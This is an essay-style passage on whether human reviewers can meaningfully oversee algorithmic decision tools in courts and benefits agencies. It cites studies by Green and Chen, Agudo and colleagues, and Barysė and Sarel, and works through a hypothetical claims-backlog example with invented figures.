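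An agency can test whether staff notice bad advice by planting known errors in closed files. These audits need to count all wrong answers, including those that only partly follow the advice. When the AI was wrong in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 58 of the 150 participants gave the right answer, 25 adopted the AI's verdict, and 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt. An audit that counted only the 25 would have missed most of the people who got the case wrong.

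How often an agency reports the results can also affect an examiner's judgement. Green and Chen's participants became less accurate when they learned the outcome after every case, because many started predicting 0 or 100 per cent. An examiner who hears that she missed one bad denial might likewise start distrusting every denial. Results from a batch of 20 files would give her a better idea of her habits, but at 75 minutes a file, the batch would take 25 hours.

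### Can a human check legitimise a bad tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

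His experiments with Chen support the first part of the argument. No matter how the researchers presented the score, participants could not judge its accuracy or their own, and with few exceptions they did not rely on it more when it was more accurate. The participants were members of the public, though, and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did notice many of their tool's faulty scores.

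RisCanvi, a tool that assesses prisoners in Catalonia, shows why Green is concerned. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high risk reoffended. The officials were not shown the reoffending figure. Prisoners in the high-risk group may still have been more dangerous than the rest, so frequent agreement was not necessarily wrong. But the Catalan government could not cite this agreement as strong evidence that the tool worked.

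An agency could test oversight before deployment by running audits that include known errors, with and without each safeguard. Green largely accepts this. He proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a test can settle. Staff may be more careful in a test than with 60 claims waiting, and Raji and Liu show how a trial can misjudge how much staff will later rely on the tool if it appears in a different share of cases than in everyday use. The agency also needs to choose a pass mark before the test, or it may decide after signing the contract that catching three errors in ten is good enough. A test of oversight also cannot establish that the tool should exist, because examiners might catch every departure from the model's intended output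 while that output repeated years of unfair denials.

### What the public considers fair

A court or agency also needs the people it judges to accept its methods. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 296 people how much automation would produce the fairest result at each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. Respondents favoured an intermediate level for acquiring information, and less for analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing that decision. Respondents with legal jobs wanted even less at the last stage, which includes writing up the judgment.

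These answers favour search tools over recommendations and suggest that lawyers would be wary of software that drafts decisions. They are weaker evidence about summaries, which both gather and analyse information. The survey was exploratory and measured what people thought was fair, not how the tools affected decisions. A claimant might approve of a summary tool until he learned that it had left out a correction he had made.

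### A choice for an agency with a backlog

Suppose a benefits agency has 6,000 claims waiting and receives 1,000 more each month. Its examiners work a total of 2,000 hours a month and spend two hours on each claim, so the backlog never shrinks. The agency can buy a tool that recommends outcomes, one that lists evidence on both sides, or one that flags errors after the examiner has written a draft. These numbers are invented.

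Examiners working alone decide 15 claims in 100 wrongly. The recommendation tool is right on 90 claims in 100. Examiners wrongly reject 3 of its 90 correct recommendations and accept 7 of its 10 bad ones, which makes 10 wrong decisions. The evidence tool gives a sound account of 90 claims and omits something important from the other 10. Examiners wrongly decide 9 claims in the first group and 3 in the second, which makes 12. The flags could catch 4 of the 15 mistakes that examiners make alone but catch only 3, which also leaves 12.

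| Option | Minutes per claim | Months to clear backlog | Wrong decisions per 100 | Wrong decisions if the tool fails twice as often | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 120 | Never | 15 | 15 | Examiner weighs the whole file |
| Recommendation | 75 | 10 | 10 | 17 | Examiner can override, but may never form her own view |
| Two-sided evidence | 100 | 30 | 12 | 14 | Examiner must choose, using evidence the tool selected |
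| Flags after drafting | 125 | Never; grows by 40 a month | 12 | 13 | Examiner decides first, then reconsiders particular points |

If the tool is as good as the agency believes, it is hard to argue against giving examiners a recommendation. Doing so clears the backlog 20 months sooner than giving them two-sided evidence and leads to fewer mistakes per claim. People who need the benefit suffer while they wait, and protecting an examiner's judgement is a poor reason to keep them waiting for two and a half years.

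But the recommendation is also the riskiest choice if the agency is wrong about the tool's accuracy. If examiners followed and rejected advice at these rates, they would do worse with the tool than alone once its accuracy fell below about 82 per cent. The tool could also be much less accurate than its average for one group, such as people like Hale who stopped treatment because they lost their insurance. The agency should therefore test the tool on closed files from each large group of claimants, and measure how many bad recommendations its own examiners catch.

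It could also combine the tools, with the software recommending awards but never denials. Suppose 40 claims in 100 are clear awards. For these, the software recommends an award and the examiner takes 60 minutes to confirm it. For the other 60 claims, she gets two-sided evidence and takes 100 minutes. The average is 84 minutes, and the backlog clears in 14 months.

However, examiners would soon realise that claims without a recommendation were those the software had not classified as clear awards. The agency could obscure this by withholding the recommendation from some clear awards at random, which would also show how examiners decide those claims without it. If it withheld a tenth of them, clearing the backlog would take about one month longer, but only 4 of every 64 claims without a recommendation would be clear awards, so examiners could still infer that such a claim was probably not one.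 If it withheld half, one in four claims without a recommendation would be a clear award, but the backlog would take about 20 months to clear.
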